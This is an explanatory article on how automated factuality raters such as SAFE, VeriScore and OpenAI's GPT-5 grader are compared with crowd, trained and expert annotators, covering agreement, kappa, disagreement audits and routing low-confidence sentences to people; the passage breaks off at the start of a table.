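# Automated factuality raters compared with expert and crowd annotators

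## What does an automated factuality rater do, and how is it compared with people?

An automated factuality rater, or autorater, is an AI system that judges whether a statement, usually from another AI system, is true or whether a source supports it. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, mix correct and incorrect information within a single answer, and developers want to know how often. They use raters to compare models and to train them by rewarding answers that a rater scores highly.

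The main reason to automate this work is cost. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, paid freelancers about $4 per biography to check short AI-written biographies. They then used an automated rater to check 6,500 more, which they estimate would have cost $26,000 with human checkers. To justify replacing people, developers have the rater and some people judge the same statements, then compare the verdicts. The conclusions this comparison can support depend on the question the rater answers, who the people are, and which statistic the developers report.

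### From a sentence to a verdict

Most raters follow a fixed series of steps. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built one at Google DeepMind from the Gemini 1.5 Pro model, and their paper *Human-AI Complementarity* shows its output for a sentence about strawberries and vitamin C.

The rater first splits the sentence into claims, meaning single checkable statements. In this example, the claims are that strawberries are a source of vitamin C and that they contain a significant portion of the recommended daily value. The rater then writes search queries, one on strawberries as a source of the vitamin and one on the daily value, and gets around five results per query, each with a snippet of a sentence or two. It can keep searching until it has enough. It copies the quotes relevant to the claims from the snippets. According to one quote, an adult needs 40 mg a day; according to another, from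 a US Department of Agriculture database, raw strawberries contain 58.8 mg per 100 g. The rater explains its reasoning on each claim, gives each a verdict (both "Accurate" in this case) and combines the verdicts, passing the sentence only if every claim passes.

The rating can depend heavily on which quote the rater uses. The same output contains a third quote, from an article on berries, which gives a range of 5 to 50 mg per 100 g for fresh strawberries. At the bottom of that range, 100 g would cover an eighth of an adult's daily need, so "significant portion" seems doubtful. The rater cited this quote for the first claim but not for the second.

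Jain and colleagues run the rater 50 times on each sentence, discard the attempts that break the format rules (leaving about 33 on average) and take the most common verdict. The rater's confidence is the share of remaining attempts that reached this verdict, which was 95% in the strawberry example.

Other raters differ at nearly every step. According to *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a good split produces claims that are checkable, follow from the original sentence, and make sense on their own, with names in place of pronouns. Splitting too finely also causes problems. SAFE, an earlier rater, searches the web for each individual fact, according to *ElementCheck* (2026). In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) criticize SAFE for turning one remark about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, the first being that Longwood House is a place.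 All four count towards the score. Their own rater, VeriScore, skips opinions and other uncheckable content, uses each claim as a search query, and reads up to ten results.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the evaluation report that accompanied the model, describes a grader that lists the claims relevant to the user's prompt, checks them in batches of ten with a browsing tool, and marks each one true, false or unsure. *EAVer* (2026) departs further from the fixed sequence by grouping related claims, searching only where its confidence is low, and keeping evidence for reuse.

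The usual score for a text of many sentences is precision, the share of its claims that the evidence supports. A model could score 100% by stating one safe fact, so VeriScore also computes recall as the smaller of 1 and *S*/*K*, where *S* is the number of supported claims and *K* is the median number of claims in the answers under comparison. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If *K* is 20, an answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.75, and an answer with a single claim, which is supported, scores under 0.10.

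In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore twice on the same set of answers. For fewer than half of the answers, both runs produced identical lists of claims. Most comparisons with people avoid this inconsistency by fixing the list of claims, or by using whole sentences, before anyone gives a verdict.

### True, or supported by a document

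Judging whether a claim is true and judging whether a given text supports it are separate tasks, although studies often describe both as checking "factuality". The two judgments can differ because a text may support a false claim or not mention a true one.

Many raters check whether a source supports a statement rather than whether it is true. Min and colleagues designed FActScore to measure the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, because they think truthfulness should depend on a source that the reader considers reliable. The rater in *FACTALIGN* also searches Wikipedia, and Huang and Chen (2024) note that its label does not show whether a statement is "globally true".

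The gap is widest when the evidence doesn't address the claim. One AI-written biography listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the notable films of the actress Julia Faye. Min and colleagues' annotators marked this as not supported because her Wikipedia page does not mention the film and the film's page does not mention her. Inferring this from absence is fair only to the extent that Wikipedia is complete. Such cases are common. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, 176 were supported, 9 were contradicted, and 135 were left unsettled. Song and colleagues then merged "contradicted" and "unsettled" into a single "unsupported" label, so in their data an unsupported claim is fifteen times as likely to be unsettled as contradicted.

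Amatya and colleagues measured how much the verdicts depend on the source used to check the claims. They took claims from AI-written biographies that VeriScore had checked by web search, then checked the same claims against the subject's Wikipedia article. Precision fell by about twenty points for the models that wrote at length.

Jain and colleagues come closer to asking whether a claim is true, since their human and automated raters search the open web for reputable evidence. Claims with no evidence either way are a problem here too. The task description calls a claim accurate if no reputable evidence contradicts it, but it also offers an "Unsupported" label, which the scoring counts as inaccurate, so two careful people could rate the same obscure claim differently. For research claims, even a clear source may not be enough, because the cited paper may be outdated or disputed. The verifier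 in *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches the wider literature. If a person judges whether a claim is true while the automated rater judges whether it is supported, they can disagree without either making a mistake.

### The people in the comparison

Researchers recruit crowd workers through an online platform without requiring knowledge of the subject. Jain and colleagues used 475 workers from the platform Prolific, filtered for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. The workers took a short tutorial, had to pass a quiz, and then did their own research online. They averaged 25 ratings an hour, or about 2.4 minutes per sentence, despite instructions to put quality before quantity.

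Trained annotators have learned the task but need not know the subject. In smaller studies, they are often students or the researchers themselves. Two graduate students labelled 200 claims for *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), and two of the paper's own authors labelled 300 for Amatya and colleagues. The evidence annotators may see matters as much as their training. Song and colleagues gave theirs only the search results that VeriScore had retrieved. This tests whether the rater judges claims correctly from the evidence it retrieved, but not whether the search missed the right page.

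Professional fact-checkers verify public statements for a living, typically for news organisations. In studies of AI-written text, freelancers with some fact-checking experience tend to stand in for them. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) used three, recruited through Upwork. Min and colleagues also hired annotators on Upwork, at $15 to $25 an hour, to check facts against English Wikipedia. At those rates, $4 buys ten to sixteen minutes of work on a biography, which contained 26 to 41 facts on average, depending on the model.

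Subject experts are trained in the claim's field, such as clinicians for medical answers and researchers for scientific ones. They are the scarcest and slowest group. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students to check claims in their own specialities. The students spent more than 400 hours on the work, and a single hard claim could take hours. A finding that a rater "matches humans" could refer to any of these groups.

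### Agreement, kappa and accuracy

Agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to compute, but people can easily read too much into it, because two raters who both label most items "true" will often agree even if neither checks them.

Suppose that two raters each call 90% of claims true. If their choices had nothing to do with each other, both would say "true" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of claims and both would say "false" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance alone yields 82% agreement. Now suppose that they actually agree on 88 claims out of 100:

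| | Rater B: true | Rater B: false |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: true** | 84 | 6 |
| **Rater A: false** | 6 | 4 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was available beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For these two raters, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The result is low because, as the table shows, rater B agreed on only four of the ten claims that rater A called false. Developers want to find the false claims, and on those the two raters are poor substitutes for each other. If each had called half the claims true, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76.

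The meaning of a percentage agreement therefore depends on the mix of claims in the sample. Amatya and colleagues report that VeriScore agreed with their two annotators' consensus on 84% of claims, with a kappa of 0.65, while the annotators agreed with each other on 78%, with a kappa of 0.50. They had balanced the sample between claims that VeriScore accepted and rejected, and VeriScore's 84% agreement and kappa of 0.65 imply chance agreement of only about 54%. With the lopsided labels of the worked example, 84% agreement would have meant a kappa of 0.11.

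Agreement also depends on the task. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), an AI grader and two people compared 400 short answers with supplied reference answers, and kappa was at least 0.93 for every pair of raters. The raters didn't have to search for evidence or decide what its absence meant, so the result doesn't show much about how closely they would agree in open-ended checking.

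Accuracy is the share of items to which a rater gives the correct label. It is measured against reference labels, which the study treats as correct, so the result can be no more reliable than those labels. Many studies use a majority label, the one most annotators chose. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all get the same claims wrong, the majority is still right only 80% of the time. Studies also need a rule for items with no majority. Song and colleagues call such a claim inconclusive, while Jain and colleagues mark a sentence inaccurate when their crowd workers tie.

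High agreement does not imply high accuracy, since two raters can both be wrong, for example because they read the same mistaken web page. Huang and colleagues point out that agreement between experts hides the blind spots they share, and that it can rise because a second annotator who knows the topic less well defers to the first. Low agreement limits how accurate two raters can be on average, because when they give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. The two graduate students in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* agreed with each other on 73% of claims, so their average accuracy was at most 86.5% and may have been much lower. The paper supports using its AI rater by noting that it agreed with the students on 76.5% and 77% of claims, but agreeing with each student about as often as they agree with each other is a modest standard.

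### Three ways to set up the comparison

The simplest design scores the rater against human labels, as Amatya and colleagues did. Every human mistake then counts against the rater unless the rater repeats it. A single percentage can also hide errors that run mostly in one direction. On the claims where the two annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it was far more prone to reject good claims than to accept bad ones.

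Another way to compare the automated rater with people is to score both against a third set of labels. Jain and colleagues had three raters with specific training in fact verification label each sentence, then used the majority label to score both the automated rater and the Prolific workers. This shows directly which of the two is more accurate, provided the third set is reliable. The third set should also favour neither side, which is hard to guarantee. The automated rater had learned from demonstrations by people who had completed a comprehensive tutorial, while the crowd workers had a short one, so part of any gap in accuracy may come from familiarity with the conventions of the task.

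In the remaining design, adjudication, someone reviews the items on which the rater and the human disagree and decides which was right. OpenAI did this for a web-searching grader that it ran on prompts typical of ChatGPT use. The grader and the human checkers agreed on 75% of claims. When OpenAI reviewed the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to correctly identify more factual errors than the people did, but it did not report how many more.

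The agreement rate alone cannot distinguish a poor automated rater from an excellent one. Suppose a rater and a person agree on 75 of 100 claims, and the person is right on 80. If the person is right in all 25 disagreements, the rater is right on only 55 claims. If the person's 20 mistakes all fall among the disagreements, the rater is right on 95. Adjudicating the disagreements can separate these cases, but this depends on the adjudicator being right and having no stake in the answer. It also leaves the 75 agreed claims unexamined, including any that both the rater and the person got wrong.

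## What does it show when a rater wins most of its disagreements with people?

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind argued from adjudicated disagreements that their automated rater, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), had become better than people at checking facts. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, SAFE gave the same label as human annotators on 72% of roughly 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. It also cost about a twentieth as much as the annotators, and the researchers called its performance "superhuman". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of overhyped claims, replied that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker.

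SAFE is now obsolete, but the argument used to defend it is not. OpenAI defended the grader for GPT-5 in the same way in August 2025. How much the argument proves depends partly on how the people who lost most of the disagreements had produced their labels.

### The people SAFE beat

SAFE's human labels came from Min and colleagues, who had collected them for FActScore. Three AI systems (InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the web-searching PerplexityAI) wrote biographies of 183 people, and freelancers from Upwork labelled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. Min and colleagues describe the freelancers as "human experts", so Marcus's description fits them only loosely. For about nine-tenths of the data, however, only one freelancer labelled each fact.

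The freelancers also had to rely on Wikipedia, while SAFE searched the web. If Wikipedia omitted a true fact, a freelancer had to mark it as not supported, but SAFE could find support for it elsewhere. An adjudicator who also looked beyond Wikipedia would then judge SAFE correct, even though the freelancer had done the job correctly.

Such cases were probably common. Min and colleagues examined 30 facts from PerplexityAI that the freelancers had marked as not supported. The freelancers had based seven of these labels on a whole Wikipedia page, often because it did not mention something that it should have if it were true. Three more labels were plain mistakes. In one of them, the freelancer rejected the statement that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*, which appears in Wikipedia's article on the newspaper but not in its article on Arbore. A rater with a search engine could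 plausibly overturn both kinds of label, which made up a third of this small sample.

The agreement between freelancers also suggests that their supposed mistakes had a shared cause. If SAFE's 76 wins in 100 held for all of its disagreements, the human labels were wrong on about 21% of facts (0.28 × 0.76). Two people making independent mistakes at that rate would agree on about two-thirds of facts. On the tenth of the data that two freelancers labelled, they agreed 88% to 96% of the time, depending on the system that wrote the biography, so their supposed mistakes must have fallen largely on the same facts. The Wikipedia rule would cause this overlap, and so would facts that are hard for everyone, but occasional carelessness would not.

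This inference is weaker if the freelancers agreed unusually often. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, freelancers with fact-checking experience applied the same three labels to other biographies and agreed on only 74% to 85% of facts. Even so, part of SAFE's advantage probably came from having more evidence rather than better judgment.

### What an audit of disagreements can measure

Adjudicating a sample of disagreements is a good way to measure the gap in accuracy between a rater and the people it is compared with. Where the two agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so those claims add the same amount to each side's accuracy and cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. Only the disagreements affect the gap. For SAFE they made up 28% of facts. SAFE was right in 76% of the sample, so the freelancers were right in at most 24%:

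lead ≥ 0.28 × (0.76 − 0.24) ≈ 0.15

SAFE was therefore ahead by about 15 percentage points. The lead could be larger, because with three possible labels both sides can be wrong about the same fact. With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval for SAFE's win rate runs from about 67% to 83%, which puts the lead between 9 and 19 points. Even a 9-point lead is substantial, if one accepts the adjudicators' standard of correctness.

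To tell how much more accurate a rater is than people, we need to know how often they disagree as well as how often the rater wins. If a rater disagreed with people on only 5% of claims and won 76% of those disagreements, it would be less than 3 percentage points more accurate overall.

SAFE's accuracy remains unknown, because the audit did not cover the 72% of facts on which SAFE and the freelancers agreed. It depends on how many of those shared labels were wrong:

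| Agreed facts that are wrong | SAFE's accuracy | Freelancers' accuracy (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 79% |
| 1 in 10 | 86% | 72% |
| 1 in 5 | 79% | 64% |
| 3 in 10 | 72% | 57% |

The lead is about 15 points in every row, so a developer can use any row to judge whether SAFE is better than the freelancers. The difference between the rows matters to a developer who wants to know how far to trust a SAFE verdict.

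Data from Huang and colleagues show that the lower rows are realistic for hard claims. PhD students and an AI agent judged the same hidden test claims, whose answers the researchers knew. The student and the agent were both right on 44.8% of the claims and both wrong on 11.2%. The agent alone was right on 28.0% and the student alone on 16.1%. The agent won 63% of the disagreements, but one in five of the shared verdicts was wrong. Someone who audited only the disagreements and assumed that the shared verdicts were correct would have estimated the agent's accuracy at 84%, when it was 73%. The researchers had planted errors in most of the test claims, so joint mistakes are probably less common in ordinary text.

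Raters and people can make the same mistake. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that SAFE wrongly concluded that the film *City of God* had received 50 Academy Award nominations, because its searches returned repetitive and misleading snippets. A person who skimmed the same snippets could reach the same conclusion, and an audit of disagreements would then not include the claim.

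The same paper introduces a rater called BAFE and supports it by showing that it agrees with human annotations more than SAFE does. But if SAFE is right in three out of four of its disagreements with people, as the original case for it claimed, a rater that agrees with people more often could be worse. BAFE is better only if the additional agreement falls mainly on claims that the people labelled correctly, and an agreement rate doesn't show whether it does.

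The lead also applies only to the kind of claim sampled, which for SAFE meant facts from short biographies. When Huang and colleagues ran SAFE with a newer model, GPT-4.1, on claims from AI-written research reports, it labelled 55.9% of them correctly and accepted only 41% of the supported ones. Evidence for a research claim is often spread across a paper, and raters that read only search snippets tend to reject a claim when no snippet confirms it.

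### OpenAI's check on its GPT-5 grader

OpenAI's audit did not report how often its grader was right when it disagreed with the human checkers, so their 75% agreement is compatible with a wide range of differences in accuracy. If every verdict was either right or wrong, a grader that won 55% of the disagreements would be 2.5 percentage points more accurate than the checkers, and one that won 90% would be 20 points more accurate.

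OpenAI's finding that the grader caught more errors than the people did also doesn't show that the grader was more accurate overall. A grader that flags more claims will usually catch more real errors, but it may also reject more true claims. OpenAI would have needed to count those false alarms too. The human checkers assessed only claims that the grader had extracted, so the comparison left out any errors in passages the grader skipped.

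OpenAI wrote that the inspection "gave us confidence" in the grader, and it used the grader for some of the main factuality results in the system card. On prompts typical of ChatGPT use, the hallucination rate (the share of factual claims that contain an error) was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for OpenAI's earlier model o3, and 26% lower for the faster gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o. The audit offers some reason to think that the grader was at least as good as the people at finding errors, but it doesn't estimate how far the grader's own mistakes could have shifted those percentages.

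### An audit in which the experts saw neither label

In a fairer test, the adjudicators do not know which label came from the rater. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* to look for errors in datasets that other researchers use as a standard. They drew 160 items from each of four datasets, 640 in total. Each item pairs a source passage with a second text, and the label records whether the second text is consistent with the passage.

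Two models, GPT-4 and PaLM2, judged every item under four differently worded prompts, and the researchers averaged the results into one verdict with a confidence level. Two of the paper's authors then judged again the items where this verdict differed from the original label. They worked separately, took the items in random order, and did not see the models' verdict or the original label. They then discussed the items they disagreed on.

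One passage described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The original annotators labelled the accompanying text, "She is the nominee in 2016", as inconsistent. The models rated it consistent, with 98% confidence, and the experts agreed. Across the four datasets, the experts found errors in 6% to 21% of the original labels.

Nahum and colleagues conclude that many apparent mistakes by AI models are really mistakes in the labels. Their figures also show how often the models won, since every label error they found came from a disagreement. Dividing the share of label errors by the share of disagreements gives the last column:

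| Dataset | Models and label disagreed | Label was wrong | Models' win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (news summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact verification) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The models lost most of their disagreements with the original labels in three of the four datasets, and won about 46% overall. If the models and the original labels were right wherever they agreed, the models were correct on about 85% of the 640 items. That is slightly below the original labels' accuracy of about 87%, but much higher than the models' 72% agreement with those labels suggested.

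SAFE did far better in its disagreements with human annotators than the models in this audit did, probably for at least two reasons. In this audit everyone judged the same passage, so the models gained nothing from a wider search. The original labels were also harder to improve on. For the summaries and the dialogue, each label was the majority decision of three annotators who had trained on the task through two pilot studies, while SAFE was mostly compared with one freelancer per fact.

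A second experiment in the same paper supports the idea that how often a rater wins depends on whom it disagrees with. It used SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries that both crowd workers and experts had scored from 1 to 5. Nahum and colleagues took the cases in which newer models and the crowd differed by more than one point, then checked which was closer to the experts. The models were closer at every level of confidence. The scores cover qualities such as fluency and relevance as well as consistency with the source, so this is only partly a test of factual judgment. But the experts had given their scores before the comparison, so the models' answers could not have influenced them.

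A rater's win rate also depends on which disagreements a developer adjudicates. In the main experiment, when the models were more than 95% confident in a label that contradicted the original label, the original was wrong over two-thirds of the time. At lower confidence, the models did worse. A developer who adjudicated only the most confident disagreements would therefore report a much higher win rate than one who sampled at random.

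### How consistent were the experts, the crowd and the models?

Before discussing the contested items, the two experts agreed on only 75.7% of them, so for about a quarter of the items the winner depended on which expert one asked. Discussion raised their agreement to 93.2%. In 69.3% of the changes, an expert who had called a text consistent switched to inconsistent, usually because the other expert had noticed a discrepancy. A single adjudicator would probably have missed many of these discrepancies and sided too often with the "consistent" label.

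If an adjudicator's mistakes are random, they pull the win rate towards 50%, as coin tosses would, and make a real lead look smaller than it is. If the adjudicator tends to make the same mistakes as the rater, the win rate makes the rater look better than it is.

Nahum and colleagues also had crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk label 400 of the items, three workers to each. They measured consistency with Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa that allows for more than two raters. The experts judged only contested items, so the right-hand column gives the fairer comparison:

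| Group | Kappa, all items labelled | Kappa, contested items only |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts, before discussion | – | 0.49 |
| Two experts, after discussion | – | 0.85 |
| Crowd workers | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 with four prompts | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| PaLM2 with four prompts | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Four different models | 0.52 | 0.39 |

The crowd workers agreed with one another barely more often than they would have by chance, even after the researchers rejected 1,163 submissions for faults such as copied or meaningless explanations. Even among the items that all three workers called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original and the corrected labels. Nahum and colleagues deliberately recruited workers with minimal qualifications and note that better-trained crowds would probably do better.

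They are too generous in reading the high figures for GPT-4 and PaLM2 as a sign that these models approach the consistency of experts. A model that answers the same question under four wordings is like one person asked four times, and will repeat its own misconceptions. The row for four different models is closer to a comparison between separate people. On contested items, its figure is lower than even the experts' figure from before their discussion, although two of the four models were small and weak and lowered the average.

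### A third judge with habits of their own

Organisers of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations for search systems, faced the same problem on a larger scale. Participants in a 2024 track built systems that answer questions with citations, and judges decided whether each cited passage gave full, partial or no support to the sentence citing it. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's judgements on about 11,000 pairs of sentences and passages with those of human judges trained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

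On 22 questions, the human judges worked without help, and GPT-4o chose the same label 56% of the time. On another 14, the judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of the rise may reflect differences between the questions, but people may also tend to accept a label they are shown unless it is obviously wrong. The same tendency could affect an adjudicator who knows which verdict the rater gave.

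Thakur and colleagues had an independent judge label 537 sampled disagreements between GPT-4o and the NIST judges from scratch. Where the NIST judges had worked unaided, the independent judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time, with the NIST judge 31% of the time, and with neither 18% of the time. Where the NIST judges had seen GPT-4o's label, the independent judge agreed with GPT-4o 52% of the time and with the NIST judge 37% of the time. GPT-4o and the unaided NIST judges disagreed in 44% of cases, so GPT-4o's 20-point lead on those disagreements implies a lead of roughly 9 points across all unaided cases (0.44 × 0.20).

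Some of the human errors were clear. One answer stated that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The cited passage gives both ages, yet the NIST judge marked the passage as no support. Thakur and colleagues found that human judges overlooked facts in the middle or at the end of passages, and sometimes appeared to rely on what they already knew. GPT-4o instead missed details at the end of a sentence, and sometimes labeled a passage as partial support when it shared only the sentence's general theme.

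The overall result is harder to interpret than these examples, because each judge favoured a different label. In the sample of disagreements, GPT-4o labelled about half of the pairs as partial support, the NIST judges labelled 47% as no support, and the independent judge labelled 50% as full support. The independent judge was the most lenient of the three, and GPT-4o was more lenient than the NIST judges. A lenient adjudicator will agree more often with the more lenient side, even if both sides read equally carefully. The result may therefore partly reflect where each judge drew the line between labels, and a stricter independent judge might have agreed more often with the NIST judges.

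Thakur and colleagues also tried an AI adjudicator, Llama 3.1 405B. On the unaided questions, its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the NIST judges. The independent human's kappa with GPT-4o was only 0.29. If the researchers had relied on Llama alone, GPT-4o would have appeared to win by much more. They take this as a sign that different language models tend to give similar labels, which makes one model a poor choice to settle disputes between another model and a person.

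### Re-auditing published datasets

Huang and colleagues applied the same reasoning to three existing datasets, using their verifier, DeepFact-Eval. They ran it on each dataset, collected its disagreements with the published labels, and had people review them. The "before" column shows how often the verifier matched the published labels:

| Dataset | Claims tested | Disagreements | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
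|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 188 | 29 | 84.6% | 94.7% |
| Factcheck-Bench | 200 | 36 | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| ExpertQA | 200 | 90 | 55.0% | not settled |

SciFact contains scientific claims with labels based on the abstracts of research papers. Reviewers first checked whether the abstract justified the published label, and in 12 of the 29 cases they decided that it did not. For the other 17, experts compared the dataset's explanation with the verifier's, without knowing which was which. They favoured the dataset in 6 cases and the verifier in 4, and could not decide on the other 7.

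To reach 94.7%, Huang and colleagues credited the verifier with all 12 cases from the first stage and 40% of the remaining 17. The first step is questionable because that stage tested only whether the abstract justified the dataset's label. When it does not, the opposite label may lack support too. Crediting the verifier only with the 4 cases it won in the blind comparison gives an accuracy of 87%, while crediting it with every case except the 6 it lost gives 97%. The reported figure lies within this range, but the blind comparison alone does not establish it.

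Some of the SciFact disputes concern the difference between a supported claim and a true one. One claim states that ADHD medication does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The dataset's abstract supports it, but the verifier rejected it because newer studies with longer follow-up found a modest increase in the risk of cardiovascular disease. The original label correctly describes the abstract, and the verifier may be right about current knowledge, so an adjudicator who picks a winner is choosing whether to judge the claim against the abstract or against current knowledge.

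Factcheck-Bench contains claims from AI answers to general questions. Huang and colleagues reviewed the 36 disagreements themselves and judged that 32 probably came from problems in the labels. Some labels look plainly wrong, such as the rejection of the claim that computing with an abacus does not need large amounts of energy. Other claims are matters of opinion, such as the claim that China's Olympic success since the 1980s has been "remarkable". If all 32 counted as correct answers by the verifier, its accuracy would be 98%. The reported 93% corresponds to counting only 22 of them, and the paper does not explain the difference.

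The largest shift would come from ExpertQA, in which specialists had rated sentences from AI answers to their own questions. Huang and colleagues used only sentences that the specialists had rated "definitely correct" or "definitely incorrect", and the verifier disagreed with 45% of those ratings. They set aside 14 disputed sentences that made no checkable claim and sampled 30 of the remaining 76. New experts judged these 30 without seeing either label and agreed with the verifier on 28.

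If that win rate held for all 76 disagreements, the verifier's accuracy would rise from 55% to about 90%. The researchers do not report such a figure, because the dataset gives no reasons for its labels and many disputes have no clear resolution. Their caution is also justified because the 35-point increase would rest on 30 judgments, and because the new experts could use AI tools and so may have picked up some of the verifier's mistakes along with its correct answers. PhD students checking research claims without such tools are not a safe standard either, since they were right on only 60.8% of the hidden test claims in the same paper.

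### Corrections in one direction

These re-audits reviewed a label only when the rater disagreed with it, so the rater's score could only rise or stay the same. Whenever the adjudicators overturned a label, a claim that had counted against the rater now counted in its favour. Nobody reviewed the labels the rater agreed with, where a correction would have lowered its score. An increase after such an audit is not by itself evidence that the rater is good, because even a poor rater would gain something from a dataset with a few wrong labels.

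The size of the increase is still informative, because the adjudicators could have rejected every objection. If they were right, it gives a minimum for the number of wrong labels in the sample, but not the total. The rater's corrected score is likely to be too high if any of the labels on which the rater and the annotators agreed are wrong.

Using the corrected labels as a new standard also changes other models' scores. Nahum and colleagues scored nine models on both the original and the corrected labels. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83% and PaLM2's from 71% to 81%. These two models' disagreements with the original labels had determined which labels the experts reviewed. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on the original labels, fell from 76% to 73% in accuracy and from second to eighth in the ranking by the paper's main measure.

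Nahum and colleagues suggest that DeBERTa-v3 had learned the errors in its training data, and their figures support this. Among the items with wrong labels, 58% were really consistent, but the model called only 36% of them consistent. The way the labels were corrected may also have contributed to the fall. If DeBERTa-v3 was right about an item that the original annotators, GPT-4 and PaLM2 all got wrong, no expert reviewed the item and the model was still marked wrong.

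A developer can remove most of this bias by also adjudicating a random sample of the claims on which the rater and the people agree, mixed in with the disagreements so that the adjudicators cannot tell them apart. The extra work is modest. If SAFE's researchers had checked 100 agreed facts, the same number as the disagreements they judged, and found no errors, they could have concluded with 95% confidence that fewer than about 4% of all the agreed facts were wrong. Shared mistakes could then have changed SAFE's estimated accuracy by only about 3 points.

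## Are automated raters more accurate than crowd workers on every kind of claim?

An automated rater can be more accurate than crowd workers on average and still be worse on some claims. Jain and colleagues tested one on 1,918 sentences that Google's Bard chatbot had written in reply to real users. Their rater labeled 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual Prolific workers. But on the 280 sentences where the rater's confidence was lowest, the workers' majority label was correct 71.3% of the time and the rater's label 60.5%.

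The rater's overall lead shrinks when it is compared with the majority label from several workers. Each sentence had 5.5 ratings on average, and the majority label was right for 80.6% of sentences. An appendix to the same paper gives 84.7% for what appear to be the same ratings, without explaining the difference, so the rater was ahead by either 7 or 3 percentage points. The scoring also put the workers at a slight disadvantage because it counted "Can't confidently assess" as a mistake, while the rater always gave a definite verdict on these sentences.

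### Sentences that left the rater unsure

The table below splits the sentences at a confidence of 62%, which means that 62% of the rater's repeated runs agreed on the verdict. The first row follows from the other two:

| Rater's confidence | Sentences | Rater correct | Crowd majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| 62% or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All sentences | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

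If the appendix's figure for the crowd is correct, the 82% becomes 87%, and the automated rater is still more accurate than the crowd on the sentences it rated with high confidence.

The sentences that the rater labeled inconsistently were harder for people too, but the rater's accuracy fell by more than 30 points between the two groups, while the crowd's fell by 11 to 16. With only two possible labels, one given in 60% of the runs is not much better than a random guess, so people did not have to be very accurate to do better. The 280 sentences were linked by the rater's inconsistency, not by subject, so the result doesn't identify a topic on which people should be preferred.

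The crowd's lead on these sentences also depends on the reference labels, which came from three trained raters. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of these labels and found them very accurate, but the lead is only about 30 sentences. When the automated rater and the crowd disagree, one wrong reference label shifts the lead by two sentences. Fifteen wrong labels, about 5% of the group, would therefore erase it if they all favoured the crowd. Some bias towards the crowd is plausible, because these sentences are difficult and the trained raters may have made the same mistakes as the crowd workers. But errors in opposite directions cancel out, so the bias would have to be very one-sided to reverse the result.

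### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

If people do better where the rater is unsure, a developer can combine the two. Jain and colleagues accepted the rater's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the crowd's majority label otherwise. This raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%. The gain is the share of sentences that go to people, multiplied by the people's lead on those sentences:

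gain = (280 / 1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

The gain is modest, but it requires relatively little human work. At the workers' pace of about 25 ratings an hour, collecting 5.5 ratings for each of the 280 sentences would take about 60 hours, compared with about 420 hours for rating every sentence.

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold based on results from the same sentences they used to report the final accuracy, which they acknowledge is a key limitation. A threshold that works best on one set of sentences does so partly by chance, so the gain would probably be smaller on a new set. The exact choice was not critical, because the combination beat the rater alone at a range of thresholds below 74%. But the reported significance test (p = 0.012) does not account for the search for a good threshold.

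### When workers see what the rater found

The rater can also help the people who check the doubtful sentences. Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of help, with about 72 workers in each group and another group working unaided. Some workers saw only the rater's search results, with or without the quotes it had selected. Others also saw its reasoning, verdicts or confidence.

Only the search results with quotes produced a statistically significant improvement. The table shows the accuracy of individual workers on the 280 doubtful sentences, split by whether the rater's own verdict was correct:

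| What workers saw | Rater correct | Rater wrong | All 280 |
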